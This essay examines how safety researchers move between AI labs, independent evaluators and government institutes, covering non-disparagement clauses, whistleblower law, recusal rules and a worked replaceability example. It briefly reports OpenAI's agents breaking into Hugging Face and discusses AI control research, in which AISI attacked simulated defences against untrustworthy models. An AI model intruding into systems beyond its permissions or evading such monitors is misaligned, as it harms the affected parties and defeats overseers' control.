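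Many people who leave one lab over safety go to another. Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligent AI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic within weeks and helps lead alignment science there. Coxon made a similar move two years later, before giving up on both companies. Nicholas Carlini, a leading specialist in attacks on AI systems, moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in March 2025. He wrote on his website that he disagreed with DeepMind's leaders about supporting and publishing high-impact research on security and privacy.

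Departures like Leike's may make one lab safer and another less safe, but they don't give the public an expert who is free to speak. Because of such moves, the number of resignations at OpenAI may also be a poor measure of how many people the independent groups have gained.

### What leavers can say

Employees of a lab agree to keep its secrets, and that duty continues after they leave. A former researcher can usually say that she thinks a company is reckless, but she may break her contract if she describes an unreleased model's test results to prove it. This may be why public warnings often sound general. An independent group that hires her gains her judgement, but it can't freely use everything she knows.

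Until 2024 OpenAI went much further, asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Vox revealed the practice in May that year. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman apologised and said he had not known about the clause on cancelling shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not. It dropped the clauses and released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking labs not to use such agreements to silence people worried about risk.

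Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged this in July 2024, said the clauses conflicted with the company's mission, and told people who had signed them that they were free to raise safety concerns.

Withdrawing the clauses did not remove the financial pressure, since leavers forfeit unvested shares. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That made him more credible to people who thought talk of extinction was a marketing trick. A colleague with two years' service would have had far more to lose by leaving then, and might have waited.

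Shares that a leaver keeps create a different problem. Coxon still owned OpenAI shares when he accused the company of irresponsibility, so he stood to lose money if anyone acted on his warning. At Stanford in November he described the stake as "blood money" but said he liked money. After people mocked him for it, he promised to donate all of its value to AI safety organisations. He has not named them, and the shares will be hard to value until OpenAI lists on the stock market. Still, the donation could pay the salaries of several researchers elsewhere.

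A private company can also decide which former employees may sell shares in its tender offers, so it may give a critic fewer chances to sell. This threat weakens once the company lists, because former employees can then sell any unrestricted shares on the market. Anthropic's former employees have therefore been harder to punish since November, but OpenAI has not yet listed.

### Whistleblower laws

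Several laws protect people who report wrongdoing at a lab, but most cover reports to officials or managers rather than posts on social media.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids labs to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, meaning an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report internally and update the person each month on their response.

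The act covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A tester who finds that a model will help make a nerve agent would probably be covered, but Coxon probably would not have been, because he worked on pre-training. An older California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government, but racing to build superintelligence is not illegal.

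He may not have had the right kind of information to report anyway. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but was worried about what pressure would make it do in future. Axios called him a whistleblower, but these laws help most when someone has evidence of a danger or an offence, such as a test result a company has hidden.

European law gives people more room to go public. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblowing rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. They protect current and former workers, and allow them to speak publicly if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 makes a contract unenforceable if it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, including one about a danger to health or safety. Disclosures to journalists are protected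 only under stricter conditions. The Act could matter to the London staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Anthropic's stock market listing may have given its employees protection under a general American law that forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders. Companies must describe their main risks to investors, as Nolan noted when Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list. An employee who believed Anthropic had knowingly played down a danger in one of its models could therefore take evidence to the financial regulator.

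None of these laws covers a researcher's living expenses after they leave a lab. A researcher who reports a lab and then wants to stay in the field may have to find work at an independent group, and there are few such jobs.

### Comparing the two directions

News coverage can make it seem that researchers are leaving the labs in large numbers, because resignations attract more attention than hires. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within two days, whereas no newspaper will report that a fellow has signed a contract with Anthropic. Nolan called dramatic resignations "not uncommon" in the industry, which is true of the news, but we can't infer much from it about the thousands of people who stay. Journalists also tend to ignore people who leave quietly, so they probably undercount departures for independent groups too.

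The labs appear to have gained more researchers than they have lost to independent groups. MATS had 446 alumni in early 2026. If only 10% of them had taken safety jobs at labs, that would be about 45 people from a single programme. Only a handful of prominent researchers have left labs for independent groups since 2024. Less prominent researchers may have left too, but it would take dozens of them to close the gap.

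Anthropic's team of 40 would need 80 more people to triple in a year, more than the combined technical staff of METR and Apollo in 2025. Some would come from other labs, universities or Anthropic's own engineering teams, and some would be new graduates. Independent groups could supply only a few of them and still struggle with the loss. Three hires from METR would meet less than 4% of Anthropic's need but take a tenth of METR's 30 technical staff.

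Moves from the labs to independent groups are valuable for the same reason. An experienced lab researcher who joins a group of 20 adds 5% to its staff, and probably more to its knowledge of how the labs work. Her departure would have little effect on a lab with more than a hundred safety staff, unless she led a team.

Better records could show how large the imbalance is. MATS said in its advertisement for an *Impact Analyst* (2026) that its understanding of its own impact was "still more qualitative than it should be". It wants the analyst to track what fellows do after they leave and estimate what difference the programme made. That would help with newcomers but miss experienced researchers who never took a fellowship. To follow them, somebody would have to save the main independent groups' staff lists each year and find out where anyone no longer listed had gone.

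## Does movement between government and AI companies weaken oversight?

The usual objection to the revolving door, the movement of people between a government body and the companies it oversees or advises on, is that government testers may go easy on an AI company before joining it. At worst, the movement leads to regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. Saved staff lists could show how many testers joined AI companies, but not whether any of them went easy on a company first. Movement can also strengthen an overseer, because government testers can learn some of what they need only inside a lab.

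### How a job move could change oversight

A tester at a government institute who hopes to work for OpenAI might run fewer tests on its next model, or describe a failure mildly. If this happens often, the leniency should appear before testers leave, and mainly towards companies that are hiring. But the hope of a job could also make a tester stricter. A company that hires people to break its models wants somebody who is good at it, so she might look for the most embarrassing flaw she can find.

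A tester who used to work at OpenAI raises a different concern. She may still have friends there, or own shares whose price depends on how its next model does. If these ties affect her judgment, she will judge OpenAI's models more favorably than her colleagues do, and the gap should shrink once she has sold the shares. A tester who resigned from OpenAI over safety may instead be harder on it than on its competitors.

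A company may also hire an official for her government contacts. Her new job would then probably be in lobbying, policy or government sales, and her value to the company would fall when her former colleagues lost power. Any harm would come after she left government, so checking her past decisions would not reveal it.

Hiring from the labs should also help an institute find faults it used to miss, including faults in the models of a recruit's former employer. But a tester hired from OpenAI, for example, may know exactly where its models fail and be reluctant to say so.

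### Former Biden officials at AI companies

The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, had found 98 former senior Biden administration officials at AI companies by 3 August (*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, 2026). It searched for people who worked for such companies or sat on their boards, judged their seniority from their titles and duties, and checked their careers against professional biographies and government records.

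Nine days later the total had passed 100, according to the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). OpenAI had hired 22 of the former officials, Anthropic 14 and Meta 9. More than half had gone elsewhere. The group defines the AI industry broadly, to include chip makers, defence contractors, lobby groups, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that invest in AI start-ups.

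The count of 98 isn't given as a share of all the officials who left government. A president appoints about 4,000 people, and most of Biden's had to find new jobs in January 2025 whatever they thought of AI. If all 98 had been political appointees, they would have been about 2.5% of that number. The Project accepts that the Trump administration's cuts pushed out some career officials too, but says they could have found work outside AI. Because it looked only for people who went into AI, its list can't show whether departing officials preferred AI companies to banks or law firms.

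The jobs are more informative than the total. Katrina Mulligan, formerly a senior Pentagon official, leads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer, who set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force, runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. Two of OpenAI's recruits came from the Commerce Department office that subsidised American chip factories. Judging by the posts the Project lists, none of the people it names tested AI models for the government, so the list is better evidence that companies gain government contacts through hiring than that government testers are lenient.

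*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by about 24%. The lobbyists knew as much about legislation as before, so their clients had probably been paying for access to the senator.

If that holds for AI companies, hiring Biden's former officials is a poor way to reach the Trump administration. The Project thinks the companies are preparing for the next Democratic president. The companies have also recruited Republicans. Dean Ball, who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in July 2026, and Anthropic put Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, on its board in February, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53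 million on its own lobbying and another $1.54 million on outside lobbyists, including Ballard Partners, a firm with links to Trump.

Critics have also accused officials of bringing outside loyalties into government. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Jason Matheny, a senior technology adviser in the Biden White House, used a little-known law to hire staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. He and the staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. These ties look bad, but people who worry about AI risk tend to favour the same policies whoever pays them. Anthropic started only in 2021, the year Matheny joined the White House, so the shared views may well be older than the company.

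### Paul Christiano's two jobs

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). He then founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit from which the evaluator METR later separated. In April 2024 the US institute made him its head of AI safety. His job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models for national security risks, Axios reported. When he joined, he gave up his place on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

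In September 2026 Christiano became a director of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, which oversees the company. He sits on its Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He has left the institute but is still a senior technical adviser at the Commerce Department. Financial News reported that he will stay out of government work related to OpenAI, including tests of its models.

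A claim that he softened his tests to win the seat would be hard to support. While he was there, the institute and AISI published joint tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model, and two reports are too few to reveal favouritism. He would also have had to foresee in 2024 that OpenAI would want him two years later.

As he joined OpenAI's board, Christiano warned in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every lab by behaviour they can verify.

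By that standard the arrangement is weak, because outsiders can't verify much of it. Christiano's statement does not mention his government job, and the recusal, as reported, does not cover OpenAI's competitors. If he advised the government that a new Anthropic model was too dangerous to release, he might be right, but OpenAI would gain customers from the delay. US law treats an organisation's financial interests as an official's own if he is one of its directors, so it is legally risky for Christiano to work on OpenAI's models. The law probably doesn't stop him working on Anthropic's, because the effect on OpenAI is less direct.

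The foundation has gained one of the few people who have both tested models for a government and developed safety methods at a lab. The Commerce Department could have kept his expertise with less risk by publishing the terms of his recusal and extending them to cover OpenAI's main competitors.

### Former intelligence staff

Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), joined OpenAI's safety committee in June 2024. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, who ran cybersecurity at the NSA, according to *Help wanted*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

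The labs are also hiring at lower levels, mainly to protect their secrets. In October 2026 OpenAI fired an engineer after finding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty to illegally intercepting communications. Anthropic filled 9 counter-intelligence jobs in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November, and OpenAI's number rose from 9 to 22, according to data from the hiring tracker Revelio Labs in CzechCrunch's *Nejžádanější profese ve světě umělé inteligence?*. These figures count everyone in these jobs, whether or not they used to work for a spy agency.

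Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Most federal salaries top out just below $200,000, so almost any of these jobs would pay an official more. A recruiter told Reuters that heads of corporate security can earn $1 million to $4 million a year, including shares.

This hurts the intelligence agencies more than the people who check the labs, because catching spies is a different job from testing models. It may also make the public safer by helping labs protect their models' weights, since a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards. The moves by Nakasone, Cohen and Luber raise more concern because officials who once worked for them may find it awkward to refuse their new companies a favour, although nobody has shown that this has happened.

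### The four days of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct the US institute, then called CAISI. He had worked at OpenAI, where he led an experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and then at Anthropic, so he could have brought a lab's knowledge into government.

He started on Monday 20 April and the White House forced him out that Thursday, according to the Washington Post's unnamed sources, as reported in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were worried that he had worked for Anthropic, and some senior people at the White House had not known about his appointment in advance. *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026), from the policy newsletter Nimitz Tech, also attributes his removal to his ties to the company and poor internal vetting.

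The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department chose Chris Fall instead, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a report for the conservative Daily Signal. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The Daily Signal first wrote that Burns would leave CAISI, then withdrew that statement.

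The two versions conflict less than they seem to. A new director spends his first week on paperwork, so Burns could have been in the job and still joining. The department never said why it preferred Fall, and it did not deny that Anthropic was the reason. The versions do disagree about who made the decision. The Post's sources are more specific on this, but they are anonymous, and some may have wanted to embarrass the White House.

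The administration's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models was ongoing. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the White House had considered an executive order aimed at the company, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

Under federal ethics rules, an official should normally keep out of matters involving a recent employer for a year. The department could have authorised Burns to take part anyway, but nobody has reported that it considered doing so. Without that authorisation, there was a reasonable argument for turning him down. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model with alarming hacking skills, and a director who could not work on its tests would have been of limited use that spring.

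Politics explains the facts better. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and no account mentions anyone objecting to that. The Commerce Department later kept Christiano as an adviser while he served on the board of OpenAI's foundation. An adviser has less power than a director, but a current board seat is a much closer tie than a past job.

Before he joined OpenAI, Dean Ball wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the post. Nobody has published how many shares she gave up, but a person who gave up 10,000 in April would have missed a gain of about $570,000 by the November listing. The next lab researcher to receive such an offer will know that she could give up her shares and then lose the job within a week. Of the people who have led or nearly led the institute, Burns is the clearest case of the government losing an expert because of ties to a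 company.

### Evidence from patents, fraud cases and banks

There are too few AI testers, and their profession is too new, for anyone to measure whether future jobs affect their work. Economists have measured this at older agencies.

The most worrying results come from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where many of the examiners who decide whether to grant patents later join the law firms that file applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) compares how examiners treated the firms that later hired them with how they treated other firms, and with how other examiners treated the same firms. Examiners granted about 13% to 18% more patents to their future employers. They were also more lenient toward firms near their former universities, where they were more likely to want a job, especially in years when those firms were hiring. Later inventors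 cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker inventions.

*The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that US Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later left for private law firms got tougher results, on average, in civil cases about misleading accounts. The study followed 336 lawyers through 284 cases between 1990 and 2007. It measured toughness by how much of investors' losses the commission recovered, whether prosecutors also brought criminal charges, and whether the case named the chief executive. There were exceptions, and among lawyers based in Washington the pattern looked more like favour-seeking.

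*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares federal and state supervisors, who take turns examining the same American banks. The banks can't choose the schedule, so any difference between the two groups' ratings comes from the supervisors. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The study found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks. State supervisors gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources.

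The three studies reach different results partly because they measure different things. The patent study compares one person's decisions about different firms, while the bank study compares two kinds of agency. The jobs also reward different behaviour. A patent examiner works alone on thousands of applications, and nobody outside the office is likely to notice one generous decision. A trial lawyer works in public, and winning impresses the opponents who may later hire her.

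A member of AISI's red team is more like the trial lawyer. Labs hire red-teamers to find flaws, so a reputation for missing them would hurt her. The person who decides how to word a finding, or whether to spend another week on a test, is closer to the patent examiner, because nobody sees the tests she decides not to run.

AISI and CAISI cannot fine a company or block a model, so a lenient tester can do less for a company than a lenient patent examiner can, and the company has less reason to reward the tester. An explicit trade of favours is therefore unlikely. But the institutes can embarrass a company just before a launch, and most of a tester's likely employers in industry are among the few companies she tests.

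Credit-rating agencies are a closer comparison, since they judge companies that sometimes hire their analysts but cannot fine those companies. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. It found that before changing jobs, analysts inflated their ratings of future employers but not of the other companies they covered. This suggests that staff at an overseer without legal powers can still favour a company they expect to join. The concern would be greater at the European Union's AI Office, which can fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

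On this evidence, the prospect of future jobs probably biases a few judgements rather than whole institutes. The bank study is also a reason to worry about resources. An institute that refused to hire from the labs would avoid some conflicts of interest but have fewer people able to find what a lab had missed.

### What the rules cover

US law makes it a crime for federal officials to work on matters that affect their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. A CAISI tester who starts job talks with OpenAI must therefore stop testing its models or end the talks. But she can legally test them for years while hoping for a job at OpenAI, as long as she doesn't discuss one.

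Under the same law, an official who owns shares can either sell them or stay out of the matters they affect, and if the government requires a sale, she can usually postpone the tax on the profit. She may keep up to $15,000 of shares and still work on a matter involving the company, but only if the shares trade publicly. Now that Anthropic is listed, a tester could own about 180 of its shares at the $83 listing price and still test its models. Because OpenAI is unlisted, a single share would exclude her from testing its models, and she might struggle to find a legal way to sell it before the company lists.

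A former official may never represent a company to the government on a specific matter she handled personally, and senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. The second ban doesn't cover most institute staff, who earn ordinary civil service salaries and are not senior enough. Neither ban stops anyone from taking a job at a lab. A former tester can join OpenAI immediately and explain to her new colleagues how government tests work, provided she doesn't disclose confidential information. She could also represent OpenAI to CAISSI on next year's model if it counts as a new matter.

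President Biden issued an executive order requiring his appointees to sign a pledge that doubled the lobbying ban for senior officials to two years. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Britain relies more on permission. Under the Business Appointment Rules, civil servants must apply before taking certain outside jobs, such as one with a company they have dealt with officially or one whose competitors' secrets they have seen. An AISI tester who wants to join Anthropic would usually meet both conditions. The rules apply for one year after leaving for most staff and two years for senior staff. The department can impose a waiting period, forbid lobbying, or tell the new employer to keep the person away from certain work.

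The system's weakness is enforcement. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which advised on the most senior cases until the government abolished it in October 2025, had no power to punish anybody. The Civil Service Commission now handles those cases for officials, and the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards handles them for former ministers. Departments decide the rest themselves and publish decisions only about senior staff. A department that has just lost a good tester is also reluctant to confront her new employer.

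Waiting periods also expire. Rishi Sunak left office as prime minister in July 2024 and now advises Anthropic. Former ministers may not lobby the government for two years after leaving office, so his ban ended in July 2026.

British civil servants must declare any shares whose value they could increase through their official position, and their department can tell them to sell. Neither country has a good way to deal with conflicts of interest that come from friendship or from belief in a former employer's mission. An official can declare that she once worked at Anthropic, but there is no procedure for declaring that she still believes in its mission.

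### Dependence without a change of job

An institute can become reluctant to criticise a lab even if none of its staff want to work there. AISI and CAISI rely on companies' agreement to test most unreleased models, so a company can punish a harsh report by refusing access next time. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from AISI in September. Nobody has shown that this was a punishment, but testers now have reason to worry about losing access.

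If fear of losing access makes institutes cautious, they should publish more freely about models they can test without permission. CAISI has published assessments of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, Chinese models that anyone can download, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, while members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its evaluations. That fits the prediction, but it may simply be that American officials like pointing out the faults of Chinese models.

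Governments are also customers of AI labs. In April the NSA was using Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had shared with only about 40 organisations, even though the Pentagon had called the company a security risk. An agency that relies on a model to find weaknesses in software has a reason not to anger its maker. But labs also depend on the US government, which can coerce them even though its testing institute cannot. In June the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks, until the company had dealt with the department's security concerns.

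Non-profit evaluators lack government backing. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR disclosed this requirement, so readers could take it into account, and said that none of its other published reports had needed such approval. METR has also worked on a subject embarrassing to OpenAI, publishing the first independent findings on how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

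An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the terms of an inspection can matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues moved a random half of several hundred factories to a system in which officials assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

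AI evaluators are in a somewhat different position. METR does not take payment from the labs for its evaluations, and a donor who pays for honest testing would be unhappy with a whitewash. But labs still choose which outsiders to admit, as the Gujarat factories chose their auditors. The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking that choice away from the factories.

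Evaluators who work inside a lab face subtler pressure. Apollo's team at OpenAI will spend four months among people who may become friends, sources or employers. OpenAI could also use the placement to assess them as potential hires.

Bank supervisors know this problem well. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed examiners inside the largest banks, and in 2011 it sent Carmen Segarra to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. She says her superiors pressed her to change the finding and fired her in 2012 when she refused. The New York Fed denied firing her for that reason, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. She had secretly recorded dozens of hours of meetings, and on the recordings some examiners sound anxious not to offend Goldman, even though it had no power to remove them.

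OpenAI can decline to renew Apollo's contract. Apollo has a right to publish its findings, which Segarra did not have, but that right does not ensure that an evaluator will ask an awkward question in a meeting with people she sees every day.

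## Does hiring for one safety strategy weaken the others?

Apollo's researchers will spend four months inside OpenAI but remain Apollo's employees. When a lab hires a researcher outright, her old group loses her. People in the field disagree about how much that matters. Some think lab hiring reduces the number of people who can check the labs. Others think safety work does the most good inside labs, people who change employers spread skill and trust, or enough newcomers are arriving to make up for any loss.

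Safety strategies include making models safe from within the labs, testing them from outside, and persuading governments to slow the labs down. A single hire could help one of these strategies and weaken another.

### The case for working inside a lab

A safety researcher at a frontier lab can use its models and computers and work directly with the people she needs to influence, according to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). For example, someone who writes a company's rules for releasing models can talk to the people who will have to follow them. 80,000 Hours thinks such jobs can reduce risk even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall, because they target specific dangers such as the theft of a model's weights.

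80,000 Hours is still cautious and recommends avoiding most other lab jobs, whose main effect is to speed up AI, unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) explains that 80,000 Hours rewrote its guidance because events since 2023 had made it more concerned. OpenAI, for example, had publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to the team that Jan Leike helped to lead. The team reportedly never received that share, and OpenAI dissolved the team after Leike and others resigned. A researcher who joins a lab for its computing power may therefore not get to use it.

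In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith defends in detail his decision to take a lab job while fearing what labs do. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that. He accepts that his work on Claude's specification, the document that describes how the model should behave, might not address the main danger, which could come from models that disobey it. But he thinks some danger would remain even if models obeyed it, and that his training suits him to the job.

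Carlsmith also considered whether Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. Concentration could produce groupthink, discourage criticism of Anthropic, and leave the field exposed if the company went wrong. He called this a real concern but said he was "mostly just biting the bullet", arguing that his particular job is notably better done at Anthropic. That is a good reason for somebody writing Claude's specification, but it would not apply to an engineer who tests models for dangerous skills, because METR and AISI do that work too.

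He also preferred the present AI industry to an imaginary one without Anthropic. But in a footnote he warned that a fair comparison has to include what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be at independent groups or universities, and others might be making a rival's models more powerful.

A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith would accept Anthropic shares, since he could lose a lot of money if he concluded that a model was unsafe to release. Carlsmith had already written that he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave the company or see the shares fall, but he admitted that some risk of bias remained.

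The argument for lab jobs is strongest at labs that employ few safety researchers. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagined a reckless lab where only ten employees cared about the risk of a model turning against its developers. They might have about 3% of the company's computing power, and could use only safety measures that needed few resources and did not slow anyone else down. Shlegeris thought they could still substantially reduce the risk.

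Several readers doubted it. One, drawing on experience at Google, wrote that almost every useful measure makes somebody's work harder, and that the ten would probably get closer to 0.3% of the computing power. He thought they might still manage to monitor how the company used its own models.

Shlegeris does not think the argument applies to Anthropic, where many people would already try to put safety measures in place. Mark Xu, in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, argues that Google DeepMind may end up with the most capable models because it has many talented people and owns its computers, while Anthropic rents them. But he thinks Anthropic is a more pleasant place for safety researchers to work because it has a stronger safety culture. If Xu is right, Anthropic's hiring could weaken safety work at another lab as well as outside the labs.

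### The case for staying outside

Geoffrey Irving once believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do fit better inside a lab, so when he left DeepMind for AISI, he thought he was setting that research aside to advise on policy. He called this view "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*.

Irving still thinks some work is easiest at a lab, such as experiments that need full-scale reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding good answers) and research that requires access to every internal detail of the most capable models. But people who do that work can easily come to think it is the only work that matters. They also share tastes and habits of thought, so labs try a fairly narrow range of strategies. Those strategies may fail, and independent groups could try others.

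Irving's judgement deserves weight because he has led research on both sides and gave up a view that favoured his old employers. But he also had reasons to praise independent research, since he was about to start a non-profit and was recruiting for AISI. He did not say which strategies the labs neglect.

Research on AI control, or containing untrustworthy models, gives Irving's argument some support. When AISI began studying it, no lab had control defences, so AISI built simulated ones and attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced systems that monitor their models' actions. AISI's work shows that outsiders can study a defence before any lab uses it, though Irving does not claim that this work caused the labs to introduce their systems.

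If he is right about the narrowness, counting the researchers hired understates the loss to other safety strategies. An evaluator with an unusual research plan who joins Anthropic may drop the plan, and perhaps nobody else will take it up.

Some critics oppose lab jobs altogether. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that no lab has a workable way to align AI that is smarter than people, and that one more researcher would do little to change that. It adds that a researcher who found something important might have signed an agreement not to share it. The secrecy argument is stronger, because one more researcher at a small non-profit may not do much to solve the problem either, but she can at least publish what she finds.

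Another critic, replying to Carlsmith, thought he should have worked toward an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator. Sixteen readers marked that comment as wrong and three as right, although people who read a safety researcher's farewell post are not a random sample. Carlsmith had argued that labs can help bring about restraint, for instance by publishing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. But he was wary of relying on Anthropic to do this when it would seriously damage its business.

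### Circulation and newcomers

People who leave the labs can take what they learned with them. In *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours tells lab employees that their expertise and influence "may disappear soon", and names Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo as people who left OpenAI and used theirs elsewhere. Carlsmith also expected to learn a great deal at Anthropic, even if he didn't stay.

An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours tried to estimate the benefit of working on AI capabilities before moving to safety. About 6,000 authors attended the NeurIPS conference in 2021, so one more person would add about 1/6,000 to capabilities work. That person might later lead a new area of safety research and have a much larger effect there. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify harmful jobs.

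The argument also depends on people coming back from the labs. The labs' pay and shares discourage that, and 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues can also gradually change a person's views. Too few prominent people have moved from labs to independent groups so far to replace most of what those groups lose.

Newcomers are more numerous. About 2,000 people are expected to finish safety fellowships in 2026, and many more want to enter the field. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some take fewer people than they have room for. That should help an institute refill its junior posts, but not its supervisory ones.

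### What one move costs: a worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a lab hires Ana from a government institute, and her output is 1 researcher's worth wherever she works. The institute has a 0.7 chance of replacing her with someone 0.6 as productive, so on average it recovers 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of a researcher and has a net loss of 1 − 0.42 = 0.58.

If Ana had refused, the lab would have hired Ben, who is 0.9 times as productive, so it gains only 0.1 from hiring her. If Ben now leaves AI safety, the field loses 0.48 of a researcher.

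Ben may not leave the field. Suppose he works at an evaluator and stays there because the lab chose Ana. If he had gone, the evaluator would have recovered 42% of his output, or 0.38, so it saves 0.52 by keeping him. Or the lab may have enough vacancies to hire them both, in which case it gains all of Ana's work. The result depends heavily on what happens to Ben:

| Ben's next step | Institute | Lab | Ben's evaluator | Whole field |
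|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves AI safety | −0.58 | +0.10 | no change | −0.48 |
| Stays at an evaluator | −0.58 | +0.10 | +0.52 | +0.04 |
| Joins the lab as well | −0.58 | +1.00 | no change | +0.42 |

The field gains most when the lab hires both, but outside scrutiny still loses the equivalent of 0.58 of a researcher. Someone who cares mainly about independent checks would therefore object to hiring both, even though it increases total safety research.

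The table assumes that Ana's replacement, Cara, is new to the field. If Cara comes straight from a fellowship and would otherwise have gone into banking, nobody else in AI safety loses anything. If she comes from a university safety group, that group has to replace her. On the same odds, it loses 0.58 of the 0.42 of a researcher she was expected to bring the institute, or 0.24. The institute and the university then lose 0.82 between them. If the university's replacement comes from another safety group, the total rises to 0.93. If every replacement comes from an existing group, the loss outside the lab approaches one whole researcher as the chain gets longer.

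So a growing pool of researchers helps most when newcomers can fill the vacant jobs. A hundred new graduates do not help much if employers have to fill every senior vacancy by hiring from another small group.

80,000 Hours rejects the common excuse that somebody else would do a lab job anyway. An offer suggests that the applicant is better than the runner-up, and the labs' high salaries and fast hiring suggest that they are short of people, which would put most cases nearer the bottom row of the table. The organisation also thinks replaceability is "usually too hard to model" to be an important factor. It is right that nobody could fill in these numbers for a real hire, but doing the sums shows which missing information matters most, such as whether the lab would have left the post empty.

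### Does a big team need another researcher?

The example treats an hour's work at the lab and at the institute as equally valuable. But the tenth person on a team usually adds more than the thousandth. One way to represent this is to assume that the value of a team's work grows with the logarithm of its size, so each doubling adds the same amount. One person's contribution is then roughly proportional to 1 divided by the size of the team.

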